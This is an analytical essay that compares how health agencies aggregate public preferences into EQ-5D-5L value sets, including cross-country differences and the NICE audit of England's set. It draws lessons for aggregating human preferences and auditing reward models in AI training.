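Some collections of preferences fit no single set of scores. Suppose three people rank three answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two-thirds of them prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts a two-thirds majority only when the preferred answer scores 0.69 higher. If A scores 0.69 higher than B, and B scores 0.69 higher than C, then A scores 1.39 higher than C, so C can't also score higher than A. The best-fitting scores are all equal, which predicts an even split in every comparison. Average TTO values avoid this problem because numbers always have an order, although that order may not match what most people prefer.

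*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* examines how such cycles interact with the features a reward model uses to tell answers apart. It assumes that each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own utilities. The proof splits the reward model's avoidable error into two parts. The first comes from treating different answers as the same, and it shrinks as the features become more detailed. The second comes from disagreements that no set of scores can fit. The differences between scores always add up to zero around a cycle, but the differences that the data require do not, so no scores can match the data exactly. More detailed features can expose more cycles, which raises the lower bound on this second part. In experiments with synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total error was often smallest at an intermediate level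 of detail.

A reward model can even go against a unanimous preference. If it could score answers only by length, and people usually preferred longer answers, it would favour the longer of two answers even where everyone preferred the shorter one. Several of the researchers behind Halpern's survey had earlier proved that this can happen whenever the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, for a broad family of loss functions that includes the standard one. Because the same weights have to fit every comparison, the other comparisons can outweigh a unanimous preference on one pair. A DCE model with 20 decrements is also a weighted sum fitted to pooled choices. Adding up decrements therefore does not rule out reversing a unanimous preference, though the theorem doesn't establish that any actual value set does so.

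Choices also reveal too little about strength of preference to identify the answer with the highest average reward. Suppose everyone in one population prefers A to B by 0.07. In another, 70% prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 4. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that A wins about 52% of comparisons in both populations. But A's average reward is 0.07 higher than B's in the first population and 0.5 lower in the second. Any method that uses only the pooled comparisons must treat the two populations alike, so it will be wrong about one of them.

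Researchers measure the possible loss as distortion. This is the best achievable average reward divided by the average reward of the method's output, in the worst case that fits the data. The theorem assumes that everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, where η measures how sharply their choices respond to differences in reward. When η is large, standard reward learning without a penalty for drifting from the starting model has a distortion of at least about η. No method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee a distortion below about η/2, because strong and moderate preferences produce almost the same choices.

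Nash learning from human feedback reaches that limit. The developer skips the reward and trains the model to produce a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average. In the three-way cycle, each answer would appear a third of the time. The mix never loses on average to the best single answer, which limits how much better that answer can be. These are worst-case guarantees, so they don't establish how much better Nash learning would be on ordinary data.

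### Alternatives and their costs

Nash learning can still leave a minority unrepresented. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that if 50.1% of people prefer one of two answers, both Nash learning and standard RLHF will always give that answer when there is no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The paper proposes proportional representation, in which each answer appears roughly as often as people rank it first.

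Pairwise data give only upper limits on those shares. Anyone whose favourite is A will choose A in every comparison, so the share of people who rank A first can't exceed A's worst result against any alternative. The method sets each answer's frequency in proportion to its worst result. In the example with the rewording, the worst results are 55% for A, 45% for B and 0% for C, so A appears 55% of the time and B 45%, which matches people's first choices exactly. With more answers in contention, the match is usually only approximate.

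Proportional representation conflicts with majority rule. If a majority prefers one answer to every alternative, majority rule requires the model to give that answer every time, so it never gives the answers other people like best. Kim and colleagues tested the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Recommendations from standard RLHF beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, but some people's favourites never appeared. The proportional method's recommendations beat a random film only 60% of the time, but every film appeared at least 49% as often as its share of first choices warranted. The method counts only first choices. It also chooses answers partly by chance, which may be fine for films but would be a poor way to answer a question about a drug dose.

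Developers could instead protect the group that fares worst, by choosing the answer whose lowest group score is highest. Suppose one answer is worth 0.9 to 95% of people and 0.4 to the rest, and another is worth 0.45 to everyone. This rule picks the second, although the average falls from 0.875 to 0.45. A small group can therefore cause a large loss for everyone else. Kim and colleagues note that such methods usually require knowing which group each person belongs to, which developers often don't know. One comparison per person also can't distinguish indifference from strong disagreement. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about the structure of people's preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of people there are, and so to pursue aims other than a high average.

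A developer can also train several reward models, each for people with similar preferences. The system could then show several answers, let users choose a perspective, or vary its answers in proportion to the population. This preserves disagreements that a single reward would hide, but each model has fewer judgements to learn from, and someone has to decide how to group people. Halpern and colleagues warn that a separate reward for each user could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Some decisions must also be the same for everyone, such as whether to explain how to make a weapon, and the developer still needs an aggregation rule for those.

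## Comparisons between countries and over time

Health agencies mostly assume that values obtained by combining one country's answers should not be applied in another. According to NICE's *The EQ-5D-5L*, agencies in Canada, France, the Netherlands and Spain accept or require their own country's value set, and Garratt and colleagues argue that a Norwegian set makes economic evaluation in Norway more legitimate. *How Far Have We Come With EQ-5D-5L Value Sets?* counted 55 valuation studies published by May 2025. Most followed EuroQol's protocol, so researchers can compare how different populations answered nearly the same questions.

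### Five value sets side by side

The table shows how much five national value sets subtract for the worst level of each problem. It also gives the value of the worst state, 55555, and of 11155, which is extreme pain and extreme anxiety or depression with no other problems. The Dutch figures come from *Dutch Tariff for the Five-Level Version of EQ-5D* (Versteegh, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2016), the English from *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, the Irish from *Utility Values for Health States in Ireland* (Hobbins and colleagues, 2018), the Chinese from *Estimating an EQ-5D-5L value set for China* (Luo and colleagues, 2017), and the Japanese from *Comparison of value set based on DCE and/or TTO data* (Shiroiwa and colleagues, 2016).

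| Country | Mobility | Self-care | Usual activities | Pain | Anxiety or depression | 55555 | 11155 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.45 | 0.12 |
| England | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.29 | −0.29 | 0.38 |
| Ireland | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.65 | −0.97 | −0.16 |
| China | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.26 | −0.39 | 0.44 |
| Japan | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.55 |

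The Dutch and Japanese sets also subtract about 0.05 and 0.06 for any departure from full health.

The state 55511, in which someone can't walk, wash or carry on usual activities but has no pain or anxiety, has nearly the same value in Ireland (0.18) as in China (0.17). The values differ much more for 11155, in which someone has extreme pain and anxiety but no other problems. Curing that state for a year gains 1.16 QALYs by the Irish values and 0.56 by the Chinese ones, so a cure with the same price in both countries costs about twice as much per QALY in China.

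### Clusters in Europe

Pinheiro, Feldens and colleagues (2024), in *In varietate concordia*, looked for groups of similar countries among the 13 European Union members with a published 5L value set. Their method starts with each country on its own, merges the two whose model coefficients are closest, and repeats. They settled on five clusters:

- Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden
- Hungary, Italy and Portugal
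- Poland and Romania
- France and Spain
- Denmark and Ireland

These groups don't follow geography closely. Sweden and Denmark are in different groups, and Hungary is grouped with two southern countries. The order of priorities varies less than the clusters might suggest. Pain weighs most in nine of the 13 sets, and France, Poland, Portugal and Romania rank all five dimensions in the same order. For extreme problems, pain ranks first in every cluster except Denmark and Ireland, but for moderate problems, anxiety or depression ranks first in most clusters.

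Some of the clusters are fragile. When Pinheiro and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the coefficients, Romania joined Hungary, Italy and Portugal, leaving Poland in a cluster of its own. The French and Spanish cluster is probably an artefact. Its coefficients hardly change between severe and extreme problems, which Pinheiro and colleagues say could be due to the methods behind the original sets. But they also report that being unable to do usual activities lowers the Spanish value by only 0.018, and that all the Spanish coefficients lie within a range of 0.14. Five deductions that small could not bring the worst state below zero, where the published Spanish set puts it. The 0.018 looks like the extra loss from severe to extreme problems, mistaken for the whole loss.

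### Choices in 11 Asian studies

*Do health preferences differ among Asian populations?* (Yang, Purba and colleagues, 2022) used discrete choice data from 11 Asian countries and territories. Each participant had compared seven pairs of health states from the same list of 196 pairs. The researchers fitted the same 20-coefficient model to each study's data, then pooled the studies two at a time and counted how many coefficients differed significantly. On average, two studies differed on 9.3 coefficients. Malaysia and Taiwan differed on two, and Malaysia and Singapore on 16.

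The count can exaggerate how much two populations disagree. In a choice model, inconsistent answers shrink every coefficient. Singapore's coefficients for the worst level of each problem are all between 60% and 71% of Malaysia's, roughly as expected if the two populations had similar priorities but people in Singapore answered less consistently. Pain makes up 23% of the total weight in Malaysia and 19% in Singapore, while anxiety or depression makes up 20% and 19%.

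Comparing shares largely removes this problem, but some large differences remain. Pain has 29% of the weight in Vietnam and 15% in Indonesia. Mobility has the most weight everywhere except Vietnam. In all 11 studies, the three functioning dimensions together outweigh pain and anxiety, whereas pain and anxiety are the top two dimensions in seven of the 13 European sets.

People in the 11 studies agreed more about severity. On average, a slight problem counted about 20% as much as an extreme one, a moderate problem 30% and a severe problem 70%.

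### The same patients under different values

*Comparing the EQ-5D-5L utility index based on value sets of different countries* (Gerlinger, Bamber and colleagues, 2019) scored the same 313 patients from a clinical study with 16 value sets. Six of the sets came directly from surveys about the 5L questionnaire, and with these the patients' average score ranged from 0.622 using Dutch values to 0.818 using Uruguayan ones. Across all 3,125 possible health states, the median gap between the highest and lowest of the six values was 0.260. The gap was widest for state 44444 (severe problems on every dimension), which had a value of −0.289 in the Netherlands and 0.353 in Uruguay.

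Value sets from different countries can differ on whether a patient has improved. Suppose someone in 44444 becomes unable to walk, wash or carry on usual activities, but no longer has any pain or anxiety. This change is a gain of 0.679 under the Dutch set and a loss of 0.169 under the Uruguayan set.

The effect of switching from one country's values to another's depends on the illness. Ben, van Dongen and colleagues (2022) simulated patients with several conditions in *To what extent does the use of crosswalks instead of EQ-5D value sets affect reimbursement decisions*. Patients with severe depression averaged 0.37 with Dutch values, 0.40 with American ones and 0.55 with Japanese ones. For mild low back pain, the American average was the lowest at 0.39, compared with 0.45 for the Netherlands and 0.52 for Japan. Restoring the patients with severe depression to full health would gain an average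 of 0.63 QALYs per patient each year with Dutch values, but 0.45 with Japanese ones.

A correlation can hide differences between countries, just as it can between valuation methods. *Are the EQ-5D-5L and EQ-HWB-9 valid instruments for measuring informal carer outcomes* reports Australians' scores calculated with value sets from five English-speaking countries. With every set, the scores correlated at between 0.67 and 0.70 with a second measure of wellbeing. These similar correlations are reassuring only for a study of who is better or worse off.

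How a value set was made can also matter more than which country it came from. *Concordance among Swedish, German, Danish, and UK EQ-5D-3L Value Sets* applied eight sets from four countries to 73,523 Swedish hip replacement patients. The sets that agreed best shared a valuation method and a perspective (either people's own current health or imagined states).

### Separating preference from method

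The choice of model alone can change a national value substantially. *Re-Estimating an EQ-5D-5L Value Set for China*, based on interviews in 2023, puts the worst state at −0.661. *Is There a Shelf Life for EQ-5D Value Sets* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts it at −0.541, apparently from the same interviews. The gap of 0.12 is nearly as large as the 0.16 gap between England and the Netherlands. Researchers can remove this source of difference by getting the raw answers from every country and fitting one model to all of them, as Yang and colleagues did.

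Interviewers are harder to rule out. They influence a simple choice less than a time trade-off, so they are unlikely to explain all of the differences in the Asian choice data. The protocol also changed over time. Spain and the Netherlands used version 1.0, which had the problems with interviewers and mild states described earlier. Pinheiro and colleagues repeated their analysis without these two countries, and the other 11 stayed in much the same groups. This shows that the two early studies did not distort the clusters, but not what Dutch people would have said under a later version. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people in the same country to different versions.

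Translation is another possible cause. If the word for "severe" is stronger in one language than another, people surveyed in that language will give up more years to avoid a "severe" problem, even if they care no more than others about the same problem. Yang and colleagues cite research in Singapore in which people interpreted the questionnaire's severity labels differently depending on the survey language. Randomly assigning bilingual people to a survey language would isolate this effect, although bilingual people may not be typical.

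*An exploration of differences between Japan and two European countries* draws on a Japanese survey that closely copied the original British one, and on later surveys in both places that used identical interview software. This rules out a difference in the task, but language and culture still vary together, so matched surveys alone can't separate their effects.

Samples also differ. China's 2012 study recruited in metropolitan areas, and only some Asian studies set quotas for ethnicity. With individual answers, an analyst can reweight each sample to the same mix of ages, sexes and education levels and see how much of the gap disappears, though this can't correct for characteristics that nobody recorded.

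Any difference that remains after all these checks is the best estimate of a real difference in preferences, though the reason for it may still be unclear. One proposed explanation for the high weight on mobility in Asia is that Western countries have better infrastructure and less manual work. But Yang and colleagues point out that mobility also comes first in Singapore and Japan, which are rich and highly developed. None of these comparisons applies every check, so the gaps in the table probably reflect differences in both preferences and methods.

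### When a value set becomes out of date

Health economists have not agreed on how long a value set remains valid. Jonker (2024), in *The impact of demographic change on value set validity and obsolescence*, writes that a value set can become outdated because methods improve, people's preferences change, or the make-up of the population changes. NICE gave all three as reasons to replace the UK's 1990s values.

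The demographic reason looks weak, at least for age and sex. Jonker took the original answers from the UK, Japan and the US, estimated how preferences varied by age and sex, and reweighted them to match the population of 2022. No decrement in any of the three countries changed by more than 0.01, even though people aged 75 or over had risen from about 8% to 19% of Japanese adults.

If a group subtracts 0.1 more for pain than everyone else and its share of the population rises by ten percentage points, the national average changes by only 0.01. Jonker assumed that each group's preferences had stayed the same, so the result does not show whether people have changed their minds.

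Liao and colleagues compared interviews held about 11 years apart in China and nine years apart in Singapore. The dimension with the most weight changed from mobility to pain in China, and from anxiety or depression to pain in Singapore. The value of the worst state fell from −0.339 to −0.541 in China and from −0.569 to −0.653 in Singapore. China's published value sets show a larger fall, from −0.391 to −0.661, so about a quarter of that fall may come from the models used to produce them.

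Better interviewing probably explains part of the remaining change. In China, the value of the mildest imperfect state rose from 0.881 to 0.967, but the first study used version 1.0 of the protocol, which was biased against mild states. Removing that bias would raise the value even if nobody's opinion had changed, though it would not by itself explain why pain overtook mobility. Liao and colleagues accept that technology and population changes may account for some of the differences, but recommend considering periodic updates.

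*Stability of Danish Population Health Preferences Over Time* (2025) is a cleaner test because the researchers repeated the 2019 Danish tasks with matched samples in 2024. The average time trade-off values for ten states did not differ significantly, and the order of the dimensions stayed the same. But there were only 100 interviews. If people's values for a severe state have a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin of error on an average of 100 answers is about 0.1 either way, so a change of that size could easily go unnoticed. In an online choice survey of 1,003 people, the weights did shift somewhat, toward mobility and self-care and away from pain and anxiety. Rough stability over five years also does not rule out a larger change over 20 years.

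Roudijk and Jonker (2026) produced a new Dutch value set in *Revisiting health state preferences after 20 years*. They kept the three-level questionnaire, which avoids the change of wording that makes the UK's new weights hard to interpret. NICE cites the Dutch work and the Asian comparison as support for periodic updating. It also cites *A taxonomy for assessing whether HRQoL value sets are obsolete* (Norman, Roudijk and colleagues, 2025), which offers health agencies a framework for deciding whether to update. A framework is useful because reweighting can deal with a change in the population, but a change of opinion requires new interviews.

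An AI developer could borrow the Danish design by asking a new matched sample to judge the same prompts and answers every year or two. The answers would have to stay fixed, because otherwise a change in judgements might only reflect a change in the models. Even then, people who are used to better systems might rate an old answer lower although their values haven't changed.

### What people in different countries want from AI

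The evidence on AI is less standardised. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Most people preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Countries formed three broad clusters, and the preference for saving the young was much weaker in the cluster that included many East Asian countries. The participants were volunteers who found the website, so the results show national patterns among such people but are a poor estimate of any country's average.

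Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta recruited representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with 15,000 people in total, for *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). People's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models did. This is a problem for the usual way of collecting feedback, because if a model's candidate answers all reflect similar values, people who would prefer something different can't show it. Similarly, a health survey that never varied the level of pain couldn't measure how much pain mattered, however much data it collected.

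To solve this, the researchers prompted a model to produce candidates that differed from one another, which helped alignment methods learn people's varied preferences. They used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons by people in the same five countries. It has far more data for each of its countries than PRISM does. However, five countries still leave out most of the world, and the results, like other choice data, have no anchor.

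Some differences concern what people want AI to be. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge et al., 2024) found that Chinese respondents placed less importance than European Americans on controlling AI and more on feeling connected to it. African Americans resembled each group in some respects, so an American national average would hide differences between African Americans and European Americans.

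### One reward, national rewards or a shared core

A single global reward would be the simplest to build and audit, and it would cover countries that have no survey of their own. Health economists have tried something similar on a smaller scale. Sajjad, Versteegh and colleagues (*In search of a ‘pan-European value set’*, 2023) set out to estimate one set of values for Europe because only 12 European countries had their own for the 3L questionnaire. Yang and colleagues advise against combining Asian countries in this way.

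A global average also depends heavily on whether it weights countries or people equally. In the table above, the average value of 11155 is about 0.27 if each country counts equally and about 0.44, the same as China's value, if each person does. Both are defensible meanings of "global", but both are far from Ireland's value of −0.16.

National rewards would avoid that, and people might accept them more readily, but they would need a good survey in every country, and many countries would have none. The larger problem is that nationality explains little of the disagreement between people. Suppose two countries' average values for a health state are 0.26 apart, the median gap that Gerlinger and colleagues found between their highest and lowest countries, and individual values within each country are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. A random person from the country with the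 lower average would still give a higher value than a random person from the other country about 36% of the time. Nationality would account for only about 6% of the total variation, so replacing one global reward with two national ones would leave the other 94% unaddressed.

A shared core with local variation seems the better starting point, and health valuation already works partly like this. Countries share the questionnaire, protocol and anchors but estimate their own weights. A developer could similarly use the same survey method everywhere, along with the rules on which people broadly agree, and let other behaviour vary.

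Statistics offers a way to decide how much should vary. In a model with partial pooling, the estimate for each group is a mixture of its own average and the overall average, and the group's own answers get a weight of

n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here n is the number of people surveyed in the group, σ is the spread of opinion within groups, and τ is the spread between group averages. With σ at 0.5 and τ at 0.13, a country with 20 respondents gets a weight of 57% on its own answers, and one with 1,000 gets 99%. Estimates from small samples stay closer to the shared estimate, and a country's estimate moves away from it only when there is enough evidence that its people differ.

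The groups in such a model don't have to be countries. Jonker found that the weight given to every dimension in the UK varied with age or sex. A developer could test whether language, religion or age predicts disagreement about an AI system's behaviour better than nationality does. If one does, varying the reward by country would adapt it to the wrong groups.

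## The audit of England's value set

The English figures in the five-country comparison come from a value set that NICE never adopted. Before NICE decided whether to use it, the health department commissioned independent economists to check the researchers' data and code. The economists reported serious faults, the researchers disputed most of them, and four outside experts then reviewed the disagreement.

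### How the researchers built the set

Interviewers from the survey company Ipsos MORI questioned 996 people at home between November 2012 and May 2013. According to *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, each person valued ten states by time trade-off (TTO) and then picked the better state in each of seven pairs. The researchers excluded 84 people: 23 who gave all ten states the same value, and 61 who valued the worst state, 55555, no lower than the mildest one they saw. Another 150 people valued more than one state at exactly zero. The researchers assumed they were unwilling to go lower and treated their zeros as "zero or below".

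One model combined both kinds of answer. It assumed that everyone weighs the five dimensions of health in the same proportions, but that people belong to three hidden groups, which differ in how far illness of any kind lowers a state's value. Within a group,

value = 1 − a × (sum of the decrements)

where *a* is the group's multiplier. The published set averages the three groups. Only 5.1% of its states are worse than dead, compared with 34.6% in the UK's 1990s set, so treatments for very severe illness would often have gained fewer QALYs than before.

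British public bodies have to check the models behind their decisions, with more care where more is at stake. The health department used EEPRU, a research unit at the universities of Sheffield and York, to check England's value set. Hernandez Alava and colleagues, who carried out the check, received the individual answers and 82 files of code, and read the code line by line. The team that built the value set, van Hout, Mulhern and colleagues (2020), replied in *The EQ-5D-5L Value Set for England: Response to the "Quality Assurance"*.

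### Coverage and participation

The TTO interviews covered 86 of the 3,125 states (2.8%), and the choices covered about 0.01% of the 4.88 million possible pairs. The auditors thought it dangerous to extrapolate from so few states and pairs. Van Hout and colleagues answered that the percentage is irrelevant, because a good statistical design needs only enough well-chosen states to estimate the 20 decrements. They pointed out that the value set for another health questionnaire, the SF-6D, was based on 249 of that questionnaire's 18,000 states, or 1.4%.

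Fiebig (2019), one of the four outside experts, accepted this reply in *Expert evaluation of EQ-5D-5L* on the condition that the effects of different health problems simply add up. Suppose people value severe pain alone at 0.7 and severe anxiety alone at 0.8. An additive model predicts 0.5 for the two together. If people would actually say 0.6, researchers can discover this only by asking about enough combinations. Fiebig cited two Australian studies in which the first problem to reach the worst level lowered a state's value a lot and further ones lowered it less. The English design may have been unable to detect such a pattern, so the criticism of its coverage still applies in this narrower form.

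The auditors also objected that over half of those approached did not take part, whereas the government's Health Survey for England has a response rate of about 60%. Van Hout and colleagues thought this comparison unfair, since their interviewers were asking to come into people's homes and talk about severe illness and death for 45 minutes. Two earlier valuation studies had response rates of 40% and 56%. The auditors acknowledged that bias depends more on who refuses than on how many refuse. Nobody can check how those who refused differed from those who took part, because the team discarded all information about people who refused or stopped partway, as its ethics committee required. The completed sample was 59% women, and the model corrected only for age.

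### Inconsistent answers

A health state that is better than another on at least one dimension and no worse on the rest should have a higher value. The auditors found that 47% of respondents broke this rule in more than 20% of the cases where it applied, compared with 24% in the UK's 1990s study. They also checked for other suspicious patterns, such as giving only whole numbers of years, which 35% of respondents did. Depending on which patterns count as serious, between 52% and 94% of the original sample gave at least one problematic answer.

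Van Hout and colleagues objected that many of these answers could be real preferences. Someone may think a slight mobility problem is worse than full health but not worth giving up any life to avoid, and so value both at 1. The TTO also allows only 41 answers. A person who values 55555 at 0.8, because length of life matters most to them, has just five possible values for the ten states, so ties are unavoidable. Rounding to whole years barely affects an average unless people tend to round in one direction.

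By their own count, which used the conventional definition of inconsistency, 56.7% of the English respondents had at least one inconsistent answer, compared with 75.2% in the 1990s study. This weakens the auditors' contrast between the two studies, but these percentages aren't directly comparable either. People in the older study valued 12 states instead of ten, which makes 66 pairs instead of 45, so equally careful people would have been inconsistent more often. The auditors' comparison may instead have favoured the older study, because it used both datasets after exclusions, and the older study had dropped about 12% of its respondents, against 8% in the newer one.

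Stronger evidence against the data came from the interviewers' conduct. In another of the expert reports, *The EQ-5D-5L valuation set for England*, Brouwer quotes EuroQol's finding that the team would have kept only 138 of 998 interviews under EuroQol's later rules. Those rules measure whether interviewers followed the procedure, so the other 860 people did not necessarily give wrong answers. But respondents seldom used the questions about states worse than dead, and a simple model of the TTO answers alone put almost every state between 0 and 1. Brouwer concluded that the TTO answers by themselves did not adequately reflect the public's preferences.

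Van Hout and colleagues defended the averages by showing that the model's errors were spread almost evenly above and below zero, for consistent and inconsistent answers alike. This is weak support for the averages, because fitting a model to data tends to centre its errors near zero even when a mistake by the interviewers has pushed most of the answers in the same direction.

### The model

The auditors called the model unidentified, meaning that different sets of parameter values fit the data equally well. Doubling every group's multiplier and halving every decrement, for example, leaves the predicted values unchanged. Van Hout and colleagues conceded this but doubted that it mattered. They have a point, because a value set consists of the predictions, and using it doesn't require knowing the multipliers.

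The charge about convergence is harder to dismiss. The software estimated the model by simulation, drawing thousands of possible sets of parameter values in sequence. The results are reliable only once the draws have settled into a stable pattern. The auditors found that the draws had not settled, even after they added a constraint to fix the identification problem and extended the run from 5,000 draws to 60,000. Some of the instability was harmless. The researchers had defined certain losses as squares so that worse health could never score higher, and the draws jumped between values such as 0.2 and −0.2, which have the same square. But the auditors also found convergence problems in the number linking the choices to the TTO scale. Van Hout and colleagues reported no such problems in their own runs.

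A Bayesian model also needs priors, which are assumptions about the likely values of its parameters, made before seeing the data. The researchers had published their priors without justifying them. They argued that their prior for the sizes of the three groups carried about as much weight as one extra respondent among 912, but admitted that this reasoning does not apply exactly when the model must estimate who belongs to which group. They also acknowledged that the choice of prior for the decrements could make "quite a difference".

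The researchers' best defence was that other models, including some without priors, gave similar results. Fiebig tested this by using their published estimates to compare their final model with a simpler one that had no hidden groups.

| State | Published model | Simpler model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11211 | 0.951 | 0.949 | 0.002 |
| 22222 | 0.703 | 0.706 | −0.003 |
| 33333 | 0.595 | 0.597 | −0.002 |
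| 44444 | −0.094 | −0.100 | 0.006 |
| 55555 | −0.284 | −0.235 | −0.049 |

The largest gap is in the worst state, where a complete cure would gain about 4% more QALYs a year under the published model. The complicated model therefore seems to have done little harm or good. Fiebig saw no reason to model differences between groups and then average them out. But both models used the same interviews, so their agreement isn't evidence that the interviews were sound.

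The way the model handled mild states did affect the values. Many people valued these states at 1, and the model treated their answers as if the true value might be higher, although 1 means full health and nothing can be better. The auditors said this would inflate the values of mild states. Van Hout and colleagues replied that they were correcting for one-sided errors, because someone whose true value is 0.97 can err much further down than up. They presented figures for the five mildest states as evidence that there was no bias, but in all five the model's value is well above the average answer. For slight anxiety or depression, the average was 0.853 and the model's value was 0.922, so curing it would gain 0.147 QALYs a year by the first figure and 0.078 by the second.

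Fiebig agreed with the auditors that the method was wrong. Its result could still be closer to the truth than the raw average, because the first version of the interview produced values too low for mild states. If so, one error partly cancelled another, which is a poor basis for deciding how much mild illness should count.

### What the experts advised

NICE's *Expert advice on the EQ-5D-5L valuation set for England* describes how the four experts worked. NICE and the health department chose them after both sides had the chance to suggest names, and EuroQol funded the work through an unconditional grant. Each expert received the data, the code, the earlier exchanges and lists of unpublished analyses. They could put written questions to both sides, but NICE asked them not to discuss their findings with one another. Both sides could correct factual errors in the drafts, and NICE published the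 reports with declarations of interest. Fiebig, for example, declared seats on the boards of two research centres. One employed a member of the value-set team, and one of the auditors was an adjunct professor at the other.

None of the four endorsed the value set. Fiebig found no proof that the problems had biased it much, but recommended new interviews, partly to restore trust. Brouwer agreed, and added that a new set might be similar. Abrams (2019), in *Report on EQ5D-5L UK Valuation Study*, concentrated on the model and thought it would be "unwise" to use the results for policy. Manski (2019), in *NICE Expert advice on the EQ-5D-5L valuation set for England*, would have treated the whole survey as a pilot. Manski objected mainly that the choice questions never stated how long the health states would last. One person might have imagined a week of severe pain and another ten years, so Manski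 saw no justification for combining their choices with TTO answers about ten years.

Manski also criticised both sides for arguing about the survey design without formally analysing what a good design would be. Brouwer argued that nobody can observe the public's true values, so there is nothing to check a value set against, and a sufficiently strict reviewer could reject any dataset.

The researchers wanted to publish several alternative models, but they reported that their steering group firmly refused, fearing that companies would pick whichever one suited their product. The group included senior members of NICE's appraisal team. Publishing the alternatives would have avoided part of the dispute by letting readers see from the start which values depended on the model.

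### NICE's decision and the replacement study

NICE's *Position statement* told companies not to use the 2018 set. They could still collect data with the five-level questionnaire, but had to convert the results to the three-level values from the 1990s. Van Hout and colleagues found this ironic because the older set had never gone through a formal quality check. The older set did have a larger sample, and the auditors found that most kinds of problematic answer were less common in it. But an agency that fully examines only the new set gives the existing one an advantage it may not deserve.

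In October 2019, NICE expected data collection and analysis for a replacement value set to be complete by the middle of 2021, but the interviews took place in 2023 and the results appeared in 2026.

In their protocol, Rowen and colleagues listed the criticisms of the 2018 set and answered each one. They used about 13 interviewers instead of 48, and each had to complete at least ten pilot interviews that were not counted in the results. They dropped the choice questions, stopped assuming that a recorded value of 1 might really be higher, and had their analysis plan approved before they began. EuroQol's support team checked the interviewers' work every week.

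A separate quality control team examined the data after the pilot, after roughly 20%, 40% and 60% of the interviews, and at the end. At each interim checkpoint it made a recommendation to the steering group, which had to approve before interviewing could continue. Auditors examined the 2018 study's data years after the last interview, when the only remedy for bad data was to start again. Members of the public also advised the new study on recruitment, payment and the wording of information for participants.

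The team did not fully answer every criticism. It still left out most interactions between health problems, although Fiebig had cited evidence that some of them matter. It did plan to test one simple interaction, an extra loss for having several severe problems at once. Abrams had asked for a measure of how well the model fits in absolute terms, but the protocol offers the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which only compare models with one another.

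The protocol also allowed NICE or the health department to appoint separate assessors, preferably before publication. NICE (2025) decided that the checks during the study, followed by a journal's peer review, were enough. That decision is defensible because the quality control team was independent of the researchers. But EuroQol, which owns the questionnaire, funded the study, and outside researchers have to request the data from it.

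### What an audit of an AI reward would need

An auditor of an AI reward would need at least what Hernandez Alava and colleagues had: every individual judgement and the code that fitted a model to them. For AI, this would include an anonymous identifier for each labeller, their instructions, the time they took, and a record of any judgements the developer removed. The auditor should also see the reward models the developer trained and rejected, since the English dispute was partly about unpublished alternative models.

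Outsiders have audited AI preference data when developers have released it. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni and colleagues (2025) examined a widely used public dataset from Anthropic, whose labellers had chosen the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. They read samples, ran automated checks and trained models on the data. They found quality problems and an unclear notion of harm, and showed that training on the data could make a model's safety behaviour differ between demographic groups. Bai and colleagues, who introduced the dataset in 2022, had reported that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the labellers only about 63% of the time.

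Low agreement is ambiguous here, as inconsistency was in England. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the reasons labellers disagreed in two other datasets and traced most disagreements to vague requests or differences in taste, such as how long an answer should be, rather than mistakes. An auditor who counted every disagreement as an error would repeat the mistake that van Hout and colleagues complained of, but a developer could excuse careless work by calling every disagreement a preference.

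A developer who wants to separate the two has to plan for it before collecting the data. The English choice experiment contained no pair in which one state was clearly better, so the auditors could not tell whether anyone had chosen illogically. Many AI datasets have the same weakness. A developer could include pairs with an obvious answer, show some pairs twice to the same person, and give others to several people. Asking labellers whether the task was easy would help less. In England, people who reported difficulty with the TTO gave fewer problematic answers, perhaps because they were trying harder.

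Researchers have mostly tested reward models on whether they prefer the better answer. Existing models scored about 20 points lower on the new, harder questions in *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2025) than on the previous version of the test. *reWordBench* (Wu et al., 2025) altered the wording or format of test items without changing which answer was better, and some leading models then did worse than chance. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian et al., 2025) instead had ten public reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions about values, and found large differences between models built for similar purposes. Newer models may well do better on all three tests, but passing them would not show that a reward represents the people it is meant to represent.

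AI reward models have a problem similar to the identification failure in England, with more serious consequences. The equally good solutions in England led to the same health values, but Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data could give very different scores once developers used them to train a language model. An auditor should therefore retrain the reward model several times from different random starting points, train a language model with each version, and compare the language models' answers. This follows Fiebig's advice to compare health values instead of the parameters behind them.

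Someone must also have the power to reject the reward if it fails the audit. NICE could reject the 2018 value set because it had not built the set and had another to use instead. An AI developer usually builds the reward and decides whether to use it, so an outside audit would have little effect unless the developer had committed to a standard in advance, or a regulator or large customer required one. Auditors should apply the same tests to the reward already in use as to its replacement.

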